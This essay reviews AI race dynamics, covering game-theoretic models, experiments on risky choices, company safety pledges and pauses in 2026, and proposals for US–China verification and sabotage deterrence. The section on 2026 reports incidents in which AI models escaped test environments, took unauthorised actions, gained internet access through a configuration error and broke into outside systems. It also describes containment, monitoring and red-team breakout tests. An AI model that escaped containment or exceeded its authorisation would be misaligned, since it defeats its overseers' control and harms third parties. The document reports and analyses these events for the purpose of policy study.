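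A worse catastrophe doesn't change the choice, because the harm is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. If the harm is 200 instead of 100, the payoffs are −28 and −40, and deploying first is still better by 12. In the original example, each player wants to deploy first if safe AI is worth more than 5, but deploying is worth the risk to that player only if the value exceeds 30. A decision-maker who counted the harm to both players would wait until safe AI was worth 55. Tan calls the range between 5 and 30 the "suicide region", which grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

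However, the danger cancels out only because Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first. If neither deploys, both get 0, which is better than −8, so a player who was sure that its rival would wait would wait too, as in a stag hunt. Tan acknowledges this assumption, saying that he models a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted, whereas the RAND researchers Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins. His argument explains why a player who expects its rival to deploy would ignore the danger. It doesn't show that the rival can't be restrained, which he would need to show to support his claim that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work.

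Fear of a careless rival makes matters worse. Suppose a player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Letting the rival go first is worth −30 to the player, while deploying an AI that brings no benefit is worth −24, so the player would deploy even that AI to get in first. This motive grows stronger the worse the player thinks a catastrophe would be, so the people most afraid of AI could be among the most eager to build it.

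Tan's main remedy is to share the prize. If the loser received half the value of a safe AI, nobody would gain by deploying first, and in the example about 45% would be enough to make both players wait as long as they should. But a winner powerful enough to dominate its rival could refuse to share. His other remedy is a deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe to work fully, and Tan accepts that nobody could afford that for the worst catastrophes. A smaller deposit would still help a little.

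Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster wouldn't slow the race, because the prize for coming first would still be there. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that it could, because racing would no longer be an equilibrium if a disaster convinced their two firms that the hazard was 6% a year rather than 1%. The results differ because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down makes the world safer until the follower catches up, whereas in Tan's model, the rival immediately deploys an AI that is just as dangerous.

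## What experiments and companies' conduct show about cutting safety

The models discussed so far calculate what rivals would do if they had certain aims and understood their situation. There is much less evidence about what people actually do in a race, and most of it comes from small experiments, scientists who compete to publish first, and the AI companies' conduct in 2026.

### Racing for a two-pound prize

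In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online, and each ran a company in a technological race. (Han also worked on the evolutionary models described earlier.) In every round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was further ahead at the end won £2, and players who tied split the prize.

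At the end of the race, a winner who had chosen Unsafe risked losing everything they had earned. The risk rose in proportion to how often they had chosen it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair, for choosing it every time. Losers faced no such risk and kept the little they had earned.

The rules imply these average winnings for a player whose rival always chooses Safe, in a race of exactly nine rounds:

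| The player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | £1.18 | £1.18 | £1.18 |
| Unsafe once | £2.18 | £2.06 | £1.99 |
| Always Unsafe | £2.19 | £0.97 | £0.24 |

A player who chooses Unsafe once breaks the tie and wins the prize, so this is profitable even at the highest risk. But if both players chose Unsafe every time at that risk, each would average only 14p.

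The experiment was completed by 340 people. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. People may have been no more careful at 90% because one Unsafe choice out of nine added a similar risk in both groups, about 7 percentage points in the 60% group and 10 in the 90% group. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once they allowed for nationality and other traits, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

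The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have a 65% to 70% chance after the rival chose Unsafe, depending on the statistical model. The type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance puts that chance at only 57%, a result that narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

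The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step behind raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern was if anything the reverse, with those in front slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the results.

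The experiment also can't show that competition made people less careful, because every player had a competitor. Some might have chosen Unsafe even without one, just for the higher pay in each round.

We can also learn little from the results about how developers would act when facing a shared catastrophe. The prize was £2, and a player who lost a nine-round race took home between about 11p and 33p, so a player who was behind had almost nothing to lose by gambling. The head of an AI company that is behind could still die in a catastrophe, which should make real developers more careful than the volunteers. But a rival's mistake could kill that person however careful their own company was, and their own mistakes could kill people who had no part in the race. Those two differences could make developers less careful. We can't work out from this game whether they would be more or less careful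 overall.

### Language models and war games

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how seven commercial language models played the same game. Both researchers from the first experiment were co-authors. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

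Each model also tended to play in only a few ways. The researchers found eleven common patterns of play, and people used all of them, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Some models responded strongly to things that had little effect on people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Models chose Unsafe 51 to 98 percentage points more often when told that their company's executive loved risk than when told that the executive avoided it. People's own appetite for risk, measured before the game, was almost unrelated to how they played.

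It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension thoroughly only on a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. When they replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the model's choices depended on which letter stood for which option. A model trained to avoid anything called unsafe might also choose Safe without considering the payoffs. The study is therefore a warning against using language models to predict how people would behave in a race, and weak evidence about how AI systems would run a real company.

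War games allow more realistic behaviour, because players can negotiate. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI. The organisers saw races destabilise the game world, and concluded that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These findings are the organisers' impressions, and the rules had many assumptions about how AI would develop built into them. The sessions show that racing can look compelling to people playing those roles, but not how often a race would happen in reality.

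### Scientists who race to publish

The best evidence that competition lowers quality comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They usually want to publish first, because the credit helps them win jobs and grants. They deposit their results in a public database, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Researchers can therefore measure how careful a team's work was separately from how important it was.

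In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) estimated how much attention each protein structure was likely to attract, using facts that scientists would have known before they started. They compared structures near the 90th percentile of this ranking with structures near the 10th. Teams working on the more promising structures were 60% more likely to be racing another team. They finished more than two months sooner, and their structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality, enough to move a typical structure from the middle of the quality range to roughly the bottom quarter.

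Three tests by the economists Hill and Stein together make a fairly strong case that competition was a cause of the lower-quality work on promising protein structures, though these structures might also be harder to solve. First, they tried to measure difficulty directly, and allowing for it barely changed the result. Second, they looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to map a wide variety of proteins and who care less about publishing first. The quality of these groups' work fell less on promising structures than other groups' did, whereas difficulty alone should have caused the same drop in both. Finally, they asked scientists in several fields about hypothetical projects and varied the amount of competition at random. Scientists who thought they had more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

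These scientists cut corners even though finishing second still brought rewards. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), which used the same database, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. A developer that expects the winner to take nearly everything would have a stronger reason to hurry.

But biologists could repair most of the damage. Later teams usually produced better versions of the rushed structures, at about $120,000 each, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The scientists had little reason to fear that a poor structure would hurt them or anyone else, so the study doesn't show whether such a fear would have slowed them down. If it wouldn't have, people building superintelligence might rush too, and a mistake might leave nobody to redo the work.

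### What companies promised

Some AI companies publish policies in which the precautions they take as their models become more dangerous depend partly on what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic reserved a similar right, reasoning that its own models would add little to the danger if a rival had already gone ahead.

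This reasoning is weak when only one rival is reckless, but it gets stronger as more developers act on it. Suppose each reckless developer has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A second one would raise the total risk from 20% to 36%, adding nearly as much danger as the first. A sixth would add less than 7 percentage points.

A competitor clause could make companies more careful, because a company that expects its rivals to copy it has less to gain by relaxing its precautions first. But this works only if companies can see each other's precautions. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it must make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

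In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*). Under the new policy, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In June it said that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*).

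This is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment, and it happened at Anthropic, a company known for caution. The case doesn't show that Anthropic became less careful in practice, because the company might never have kept the old promise, and it paused some of its training within months anyway.

### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI paused first. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported in August that the company stopped some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from a restricted test environment. OpenAI says it spent two weeks without running the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

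The company also began monitoring its models more closely. This takes about 20% extra computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), which is one of the few public figures for a safety tax. If that applied to all of OpenAI's work, the same chips would get about 17% less done. The company's commitment to safety is still in dispute. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

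Anthropic then revealed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents it had reported in late July. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), a model took unauthorised actions in one of them. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security standards before returning to its old job (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)).

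OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This pause covered reinforcement learning (training by reward) and internal use of the company's most advanced models. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed on 1 October.

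OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed training until 23 October, so for three weeks a rival holding back because of the pause would have wrongly believed it was still in effect. Earlier in the year, a review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found other weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

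In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Withholding a finished model is expensive, but OpenAI might have done so even if it cared only about its products, because customers would not want a model that exceeded its instructions.

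Anthropic's latest delay is the longest whose length has been published. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety and security work. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones. That wait would slightly reduce how much AI speeds up AI research.

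These pauses contradict the simplest version of the pessimistic argument, in which no company ever slows down alone. They also count slightly against Tan's prediction that a limited disaster wouldn't slow the race, but only slightly, because both companies soon resumed work and released new flagship models in November. If Anthropic works at twice its old pace, as METR estimated, it could stop all work for six weeks and still make 92 weeks of progress at the old pace in a year.

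### Why the companies paused

The pauses in 2026 are not strong evidence that fear of catastrophe can overcome competition. None was a long pause by a company that was behind, had no incident to deal with and had nothing to gain commercially, so other explanations remain plausible.

Anthropic's November delay looks most like a response to fear of catastrophe. Amodei says no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it, and that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Outsiders can't confirm this, but a company that cared only about its latest accident would have had little reason to wait. The summer and September pauses look more like repairs. Both companies had just learned that their systems for containing AI didn't work, and they stopped some work while they fixed those systems.

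Much of this work also protects the companies' own property. Mathur writes that Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters to make its models and the technology behind them harder for hackers to steal, and that it wants to protect its research secrets in the same way. A developer racing purely for profit would want this too, since a thief could wipe out its lead. Better security also reduces the danger to everyone, but models of the AI race never implied that companies would neglect precautions that benefit them. Anthropic's work on alignment and monitoring is better evidence of caution, because more of the benefit goes to other people. The published figures don't break down the cost of the delay by purpose.

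Liability could explain the pauses that followed incidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. A company that kept training without fixing the cause would find it harder to defend itself if the same thing happened again. Liability explains the November delay less well, because by Anthropic's account it didn't follow an incident, although the company may have wanted to prevent future claims.

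Reputation probably mattered as well. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares. But a company gives up less by calling for a slowdown than by delaying its own work, and investors had already bought the shares when Anthropic announced the November delay. If it was trying to impress anyone by then, it was more likely lawmakers and the public. OpenAI has used its September pause in a similar way, to support an argument that may be sincere but can also benefit the company. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say the pause hurt OpenAI competitively, and argue that common standards would stop careful developers from being at a disadvantage (People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*).

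Finally, Anthropic may have delayed because it had a comfortable lead. Its Claude model had just taken first place on an independent index, and its own policy now makes pausing depend on having a lead. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over American rivals, but less than a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese ones. Anthropic could lose less than this, since it can use its chips for other research or for customers while it waits. Roussel and colleagues' model predicts that a frontrunner will behave this way while a laggard keeps racing. A comfortable lead is a less convincing explanation for OpenAI's pauses, which came after failures it could hardly ignore.

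## Agreements between rival states: verification, cheating and the threat of sabotage

The company pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and each company could end its pause at any time. Two governments that agreed to slow down would have to rely on each other for years. Even if the United States and China both wanted a ten-year pause, each would be more tempted to race alone as safety research lowered the risk of catastrophe. If the risk in the earlier example fell from 15% to 5% after five years, the average payoff of racing alone would rise from −0.5 to 0.5, compared with 0 for keeping to the deal.

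Each government can sincerely promise to keep the agreement, but it can't bind whoever is in office five years later. Both sides know this when they sign. If one expects the other to break the agreement in year five, it will want to break it in year four, and the deal may unravel before it begins. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon used it in 1995 to explain why states sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would have.

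Inspection and punishment can make up for the promise that neither side can give. A state that cheats successfully gains 0.5. If its rival catches it in time, it gains nothing and incurs a penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, a state can expect to lose by cheating if the chance of getting caught is above 50%. With a penalty of only 0.1, that chance has to be above 83%. Inspectors therefore don't need to be infallible. But the victim of successful cheating would lose 1.4, so a government might refuse to sign even if it thought its rival would probably be deterred.

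### Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that breakout would be too easy for any treaty to survive. A government that feared superintelligence enough to want a treaty would also believe that the technology could decide who dominates the world, which would give it a reason to break the treaty. This is plausible, although Katzke and Futerman treat the same belief as a reason for restraint.

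Aschenbrenner also assumes that a lead of a few months could become permanent. That is far from certain, but a government might not want to risk its survival by assuming it can't happen.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that breakout would be quick. If AI could improve itself to superintelligence within a year, a state that had stopped just short of that point could restart and finish before its rival decided how to respond. Each side would know the other was tempted to do this, and might break out just to avoid coming second. Aschenbrenner points out that countries have struggled to keep climate treaties, which he considers a much easier problem.

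The speed of breakout depends partly on the treaty. A state could break out quickly if both sides had stopped at the last moment and kept all their chips, but it would take longer if they had stopped earlier or if foreign inspectors were watching most of the chips. The remedy depends on how the state breaks out. It could secretly train AI on undeclared chips, which inspectors might discover. Or it could expel the inspectors and openly use its declared chips, in which case everyone would know, but someone would still have to stop it.

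Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to make a deal with China, but only after they have built a commanding lead. They would offer China a share of the benefits once it knows it can't win. The danger comes just before that offer, when China, which has nuclear weapons, can see that it is about to lose.

### What inspectors would have to check

People can copy software in seconds and hide it anywhere, so most verification proposals focus on chips. Training the most advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design these chips, and only a few, such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, can manufacture them. Inspectors at the factories could record where each new chip went.

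They would also have to find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too large to hide, some of which use as much electricity as a power station produces. Sales records could help to trace the rest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes also using intelligence agencies, measurements of power use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. It argues that a voluntary declaration wouldn't be enough, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

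Inspectors can know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for. A data centre answering customers' questions can look much like one training a new model. To tell the difference, the operator could keep a sealed record of its work, and inspectors could rerun randomly chosen pieces of it on other machines. If 1% of the pieces were not what the operator claimed, inspectors who reran 300 would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. They would also have to test the finished models, since an operator could follow the declared procedure and still produce a model more capable than the treaty allowed.

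This equipment isn't ready, and Alexander estimates that it would take one or two years to develop. Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors constant physical access to the chips, then replace some visits with tamper-resistant devices. Either arrangement could expose commercial or military secrets. The cost seems manageable by comparison. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put it at less than $10 billion for the first hardware, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

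Inspectors would still have to interpret what they found. If a company's records listed 1,000 chips that nobody could locate, the chips might have broken, been resold or gone to a secret laboratory. Governments would have to decide how much doubt justified an accusation, and they would probably judge a rival's missing chips more harshly than their own.

### Hidden chips and the time a cheater needs

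Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Whether the other 1.5% could wreck a deal depends on how long a cheater would need to build superintelligence with them.

Suppose that going from the best permitted AI to superintelligence would keep all the world's chips busy for one year. A state that had hidden 1.5% of them would need 67 years. But AI methods also improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If a cheater's methods kept improving that fast, it would need only about four years. The table shows how the two factors combine, on the simple assumption that the hidden chips neither wear out nor increase in number:

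| Share of chips hidden | Methods don't improve | Methods improve 20% a year | Methods improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 years | 20 years | 4.9 years |
| 1.5% | 67 years | 14 years | 3.9 years |
| 5% | 20 years | 8.4 years | 2.9 years |

When AI methods improve threefold a year, finding nine-tenths of the missing chips delays the cheater by only two years. If 1.5% of chips are missing, slowing the improvement to 20% a year gains ten years. A treaty that accounted for every chip but did not limit research could therefore fail quite soon.

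A longer project also gives inspectors more chances to find it. If they had a 20% chance of finding a secret project each year, they would have a 59% chance of finding one that took four years and a 96% chance if it took 14. With the small penalty described earlier, a state would cheat in the first case but not in the second. Punishment would still have to come before the cheater finished, so discovering a project a month before completion would be too late.

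The AI Futures Project calculates that a state with the missing 1.5% would need more than ten years. The group's plan depends on this number more than any other, and it is uncertain. *Additional research for plan a* calls the group's model of covert projects a best guess and says that many members had different intuitions about it. Smuggling is an obvious difficulty, since people who bought chips illegally to get around American export controls had good reason to leave no records.

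### A slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Thomas Larsen, one of its six authors, says in Axios' *First look* that the plan aims to spread over about a decade what might otherwise happen in a single year. The plan is a story in which the American government makes good decisions and everyone else behaves as they normally would, including by trying to cheat. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if Washington and Beijing had not intervened.

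In the story, a series of alarming advances in the late 2020s convinces an American president that the United States can't slow down safely unless China does too. China agrees because it has similar fears and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The two governments move nearly all AI chips to licensed data centres, which Alexander calls "whitesites", where each can inspect the other's work. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still train and sell models there, but only up to a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time.

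In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment. The plan doesn't have to assume the systems are already aligned, because guards, restricted connections and other AI systems are supposed to keep them from escaping while they work. They build superintelligence once people are confident in the results, around 2040 in the story. If alignment still isn't solved, the pause can continue.

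Kokotajlo argues that companies should publish nearly everything about how they train models, except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He says outsiders could then check whether a company was being careful, and no company could secretly train its AI to be loyal to its own executives. Rivals would also catch up, which he wants because it would prevent a monopoly. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* supports the idea, arguing that people could learn which practices are dangerous and stop them.

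To deal with open breakout, Kokotajlo wants the data centres built under the agreement to be destroyed if it collapses. A slowdown gives both countries time to build more data centres, so the race would otherwise restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The plan puts each side's newest computers where the other can reach them, so that a state can't save its own by refusing to destroy them.

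That would remove much of the gain from leaving the deal, but it could make a crisis more dangerous. A government that expected the deal to collapse would want to destroy its rival's computers before losing its own. The arrangement is safest if neither side can protect its machines by acting first, but that would be hard to guarantee.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15% even if it did happen. Together these estimates give a 4% to 17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. Overall, he thinks people won't solve the problem in time, but he recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

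The openness of the research has drawn strong criticism. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that researchers who share their ideas will eventually find a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and that counting chips could not then prevent disaster. The commenter would rather limit advanced research to vetted people and punish them for disclosing it. Others reply that the plan tries to slow the improvement of methods, and that about 90% of past improvement depended on large amounts of computing power. If they are right, small laboratories are unlikely to discover such a method, though a single advance of the kind that made up the other 10% could be enough.

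Even if research were kept secret, American and Chinese officials stationed in the laboratories could learn of an extremely efficient method, and each government could then use it without the other knowing. The deal would survive only if both governments feared losing control enough to hold back without verification. Kokotajlo also worries that banning researchers from sharing ideas would leave the public less able to judge the danger.

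### A halt that could last decades

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement that would stop AI from advancing until people knew how to make superintelligence safe. MIRI expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since regulators in other fields demand strict precautions against far smaller risks.

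Their draft sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, training would need approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list.
- Below 10²², anyone could train a model without permission.
- Further training of models that already existed would be illegal above 10²³.

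Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using current models, and developers could still make specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars.

But if methods kept improving threefold a year, the job that took two years at the start of the halt would take less than three months two years later. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, few enough for governments to check through interviews, informants and intelligence work. They say banning research is normally a bad idea but see no alternative, because without a ban inspectors would eventually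 have to watch home computers.

Hidden chips are a greater threat to this agreement than to Plan A. A secret site with 100,000 H100s running at half their maximum speed would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in under six hours, and could perform more than 1,500 times as many in a year. Under a halt, such a project would only have to overtake models that had stopped improving, whereas under Plan A it would have to overtake licensed companies with far more chips. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the absolute number of missing chips matters, as well as their share of the total.

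Their enforcement terms are also broader. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. A country that worked towards superintelligence anyway would face diplomatic pressure, sanctions and, if those failed, action to disrupt its project. Enforcement would apply everywhere because Scher and colleagues expect a deal between only the United States and China to last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

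The United States and China would be the first members of a council governing the agreement. The council would decide by consensus, including on whether to approve inspections demanded at short notice. Taken literally, the draft would therefore let either country block an inspection of itself. The draft also supports independent intelligence work by both countries, so the accuser could still investigate after a refusal, but it would be acting on evidence that others couldn't check.

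Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, everyone would lose the benefits of more capable AI, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers over data centres and researchers. They think a race to build superintelligence would concentrate power far more. They also concede that breakout could be quick because the chips would still exist. Dismantling the chips and the factories might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, but they judged that too much to ask. They say the political will does not exist even for the milder version.

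| | *AI 2040: Plan A* | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | around 2040, if alignment is solved | banned until safe, possibly for decades |
| Training of new models | continues up to a shared, rising limit | illegal above 10²⁴ operations |
| Research | published | banned if it leads towards superintelligence |
| If a state breaks out | newest data centres destroyed | sanctions, then disruption |

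Scher and colleagues disagree with the AI Futures Project mainly about how long to delay superintelligence. Alexander, who helped write Plan A, says the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the deal will collapse first. If a treaty has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. Scher and colleagues answer that a five-year pause might be too short to solve alignment, and that governments could end a longer one early. The AI Futures Project includes a version of the longer halt in its scenario and says it might even be better than Plan A.

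### What nuclear treaties can teach

Nuclear arms control is the usual precedent. Rival states have let each other's inspectors into secret facilities, and nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues found a precedent even for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan isn't a party to the treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through a separate arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

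The history of these treaties is less encouraging about how quickly they can be negotiated and how long they last. The START treaty, which cut the American and Soviet arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Its successor, New START, broke down in 2023 over the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026. Alexander also cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years.

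Nuclear treaties could tolerate some cheating, but a treaty to prevent superintelligence might fail completely the first time anyone broke it. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. If Russia had hidden another 50, the United States could still have retaliated, so Russia would have gained little. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet most people still consider that treaty a success.

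In one respect, AI is more favourable to a deal than nuclear weapons are. Kokotajlo argues that superintelligence could turn against the country that has it or help a president become a dictator, so each government has more reason to restrain itself even if its rival does not. A country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn against it, and a president can't easily use them to take power.

He also suggests a different model, the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries did not trust each other, and Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, but their officials constantly coordinated plans and supplies. He imagines hundreds of Chinese and American officials working together in the same way. They could then adjust the rules as AI changed, which would not be possible with a treaty that took nine years to negotiate. But the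 wartime allies had a visible common enemy, and their alliance ended soon after they defeated it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain one another without signing anything. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' position. Rivals could threaten covert interference, cyberattacks or, at worst, physical attacks on data centres. If every state expected such a response, none would try to dominate the others.

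For the threat of sabotage to work as a deterrent, each state would have to see enough of what its rivals were doing to recognise a bid for dominance. The states would also need a shared understanding of which actions would provoke an attack. A would-be attacker would have to be able to stop the project and willing to accept the consequences.

The threat of sabotage may be more credible than many nuclear threats. In the earlier example, a state that lets its rival build superintelligence loses 2.2 on average, and 1.35 of that comes from the danger that the rival will lose control. That state would therefore have a reason to act even if it trusted its rival's intentions. Sabotage would also do less harm than a nuclear strike, at least at first. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose putting data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

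The obvious weakness is that a state may misjudge what its rival is doing. A missile launch is a distinct event, but AI improves gradually, and a data centre doing dangerous research may look the same as one doing ordinary work. Suppose a state makes a bid for superintelligence in one year out of twenty, and its rival's spies notice 90% of real attempts but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Only about a third of their alarms would then be true.

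A state might attack even though such an alarm is probably false. If sabotage works 90% of the time, attacking prevents an average loss of about 0.64, which would outweigh a loss of 0.5 from the attack itself, including the risk of war. If sabotage worked only half the time, attacking would prevent an average loss of 0.35, and the state would hold back. Better sabotage can therefore lead to more attacks on projects that posed no threat.

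David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI agreement, argued in 2025 that waiting until AI began to improve itself would leave too little time to respond, and that rivals would struggle to tell when this had begun. Drawing the line earlier would allow more time but would require states to threaten war over what is still normal commercial work. In another 2025 reply, three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence and warned that a policy of preventive attack could itself be destabilising.

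Even a small attack could lead to escalation. The victim of covert sabotage might not know who was responsible, or might fear that the attacker was preparing something worse. The victim could retaliate, or move its AI work to protected and secret sites, where rivals would be less able to judge what it was doing. Deterrence by sabotage requires states to see what their rivals are building, but the threat of sabotage gives those rivals a reason to hide it. Successful sabotage also only delays a project, since researchers keep their knowledge and can rebuild.

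Verified agreements are safer partly because openness protects a state that keeps its word. Both Plan A and MIRI's draft still rely on the threat of force if a state openly breaks the agreement. But inspectors could make false alarms rarer, and governments could agree in advance on which violations would justify which responses.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The most direct protection against a false alarm is a way for each government to ask the other what is happening. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either superpower could assure the other that a similar intrusion wasn't deliberate.

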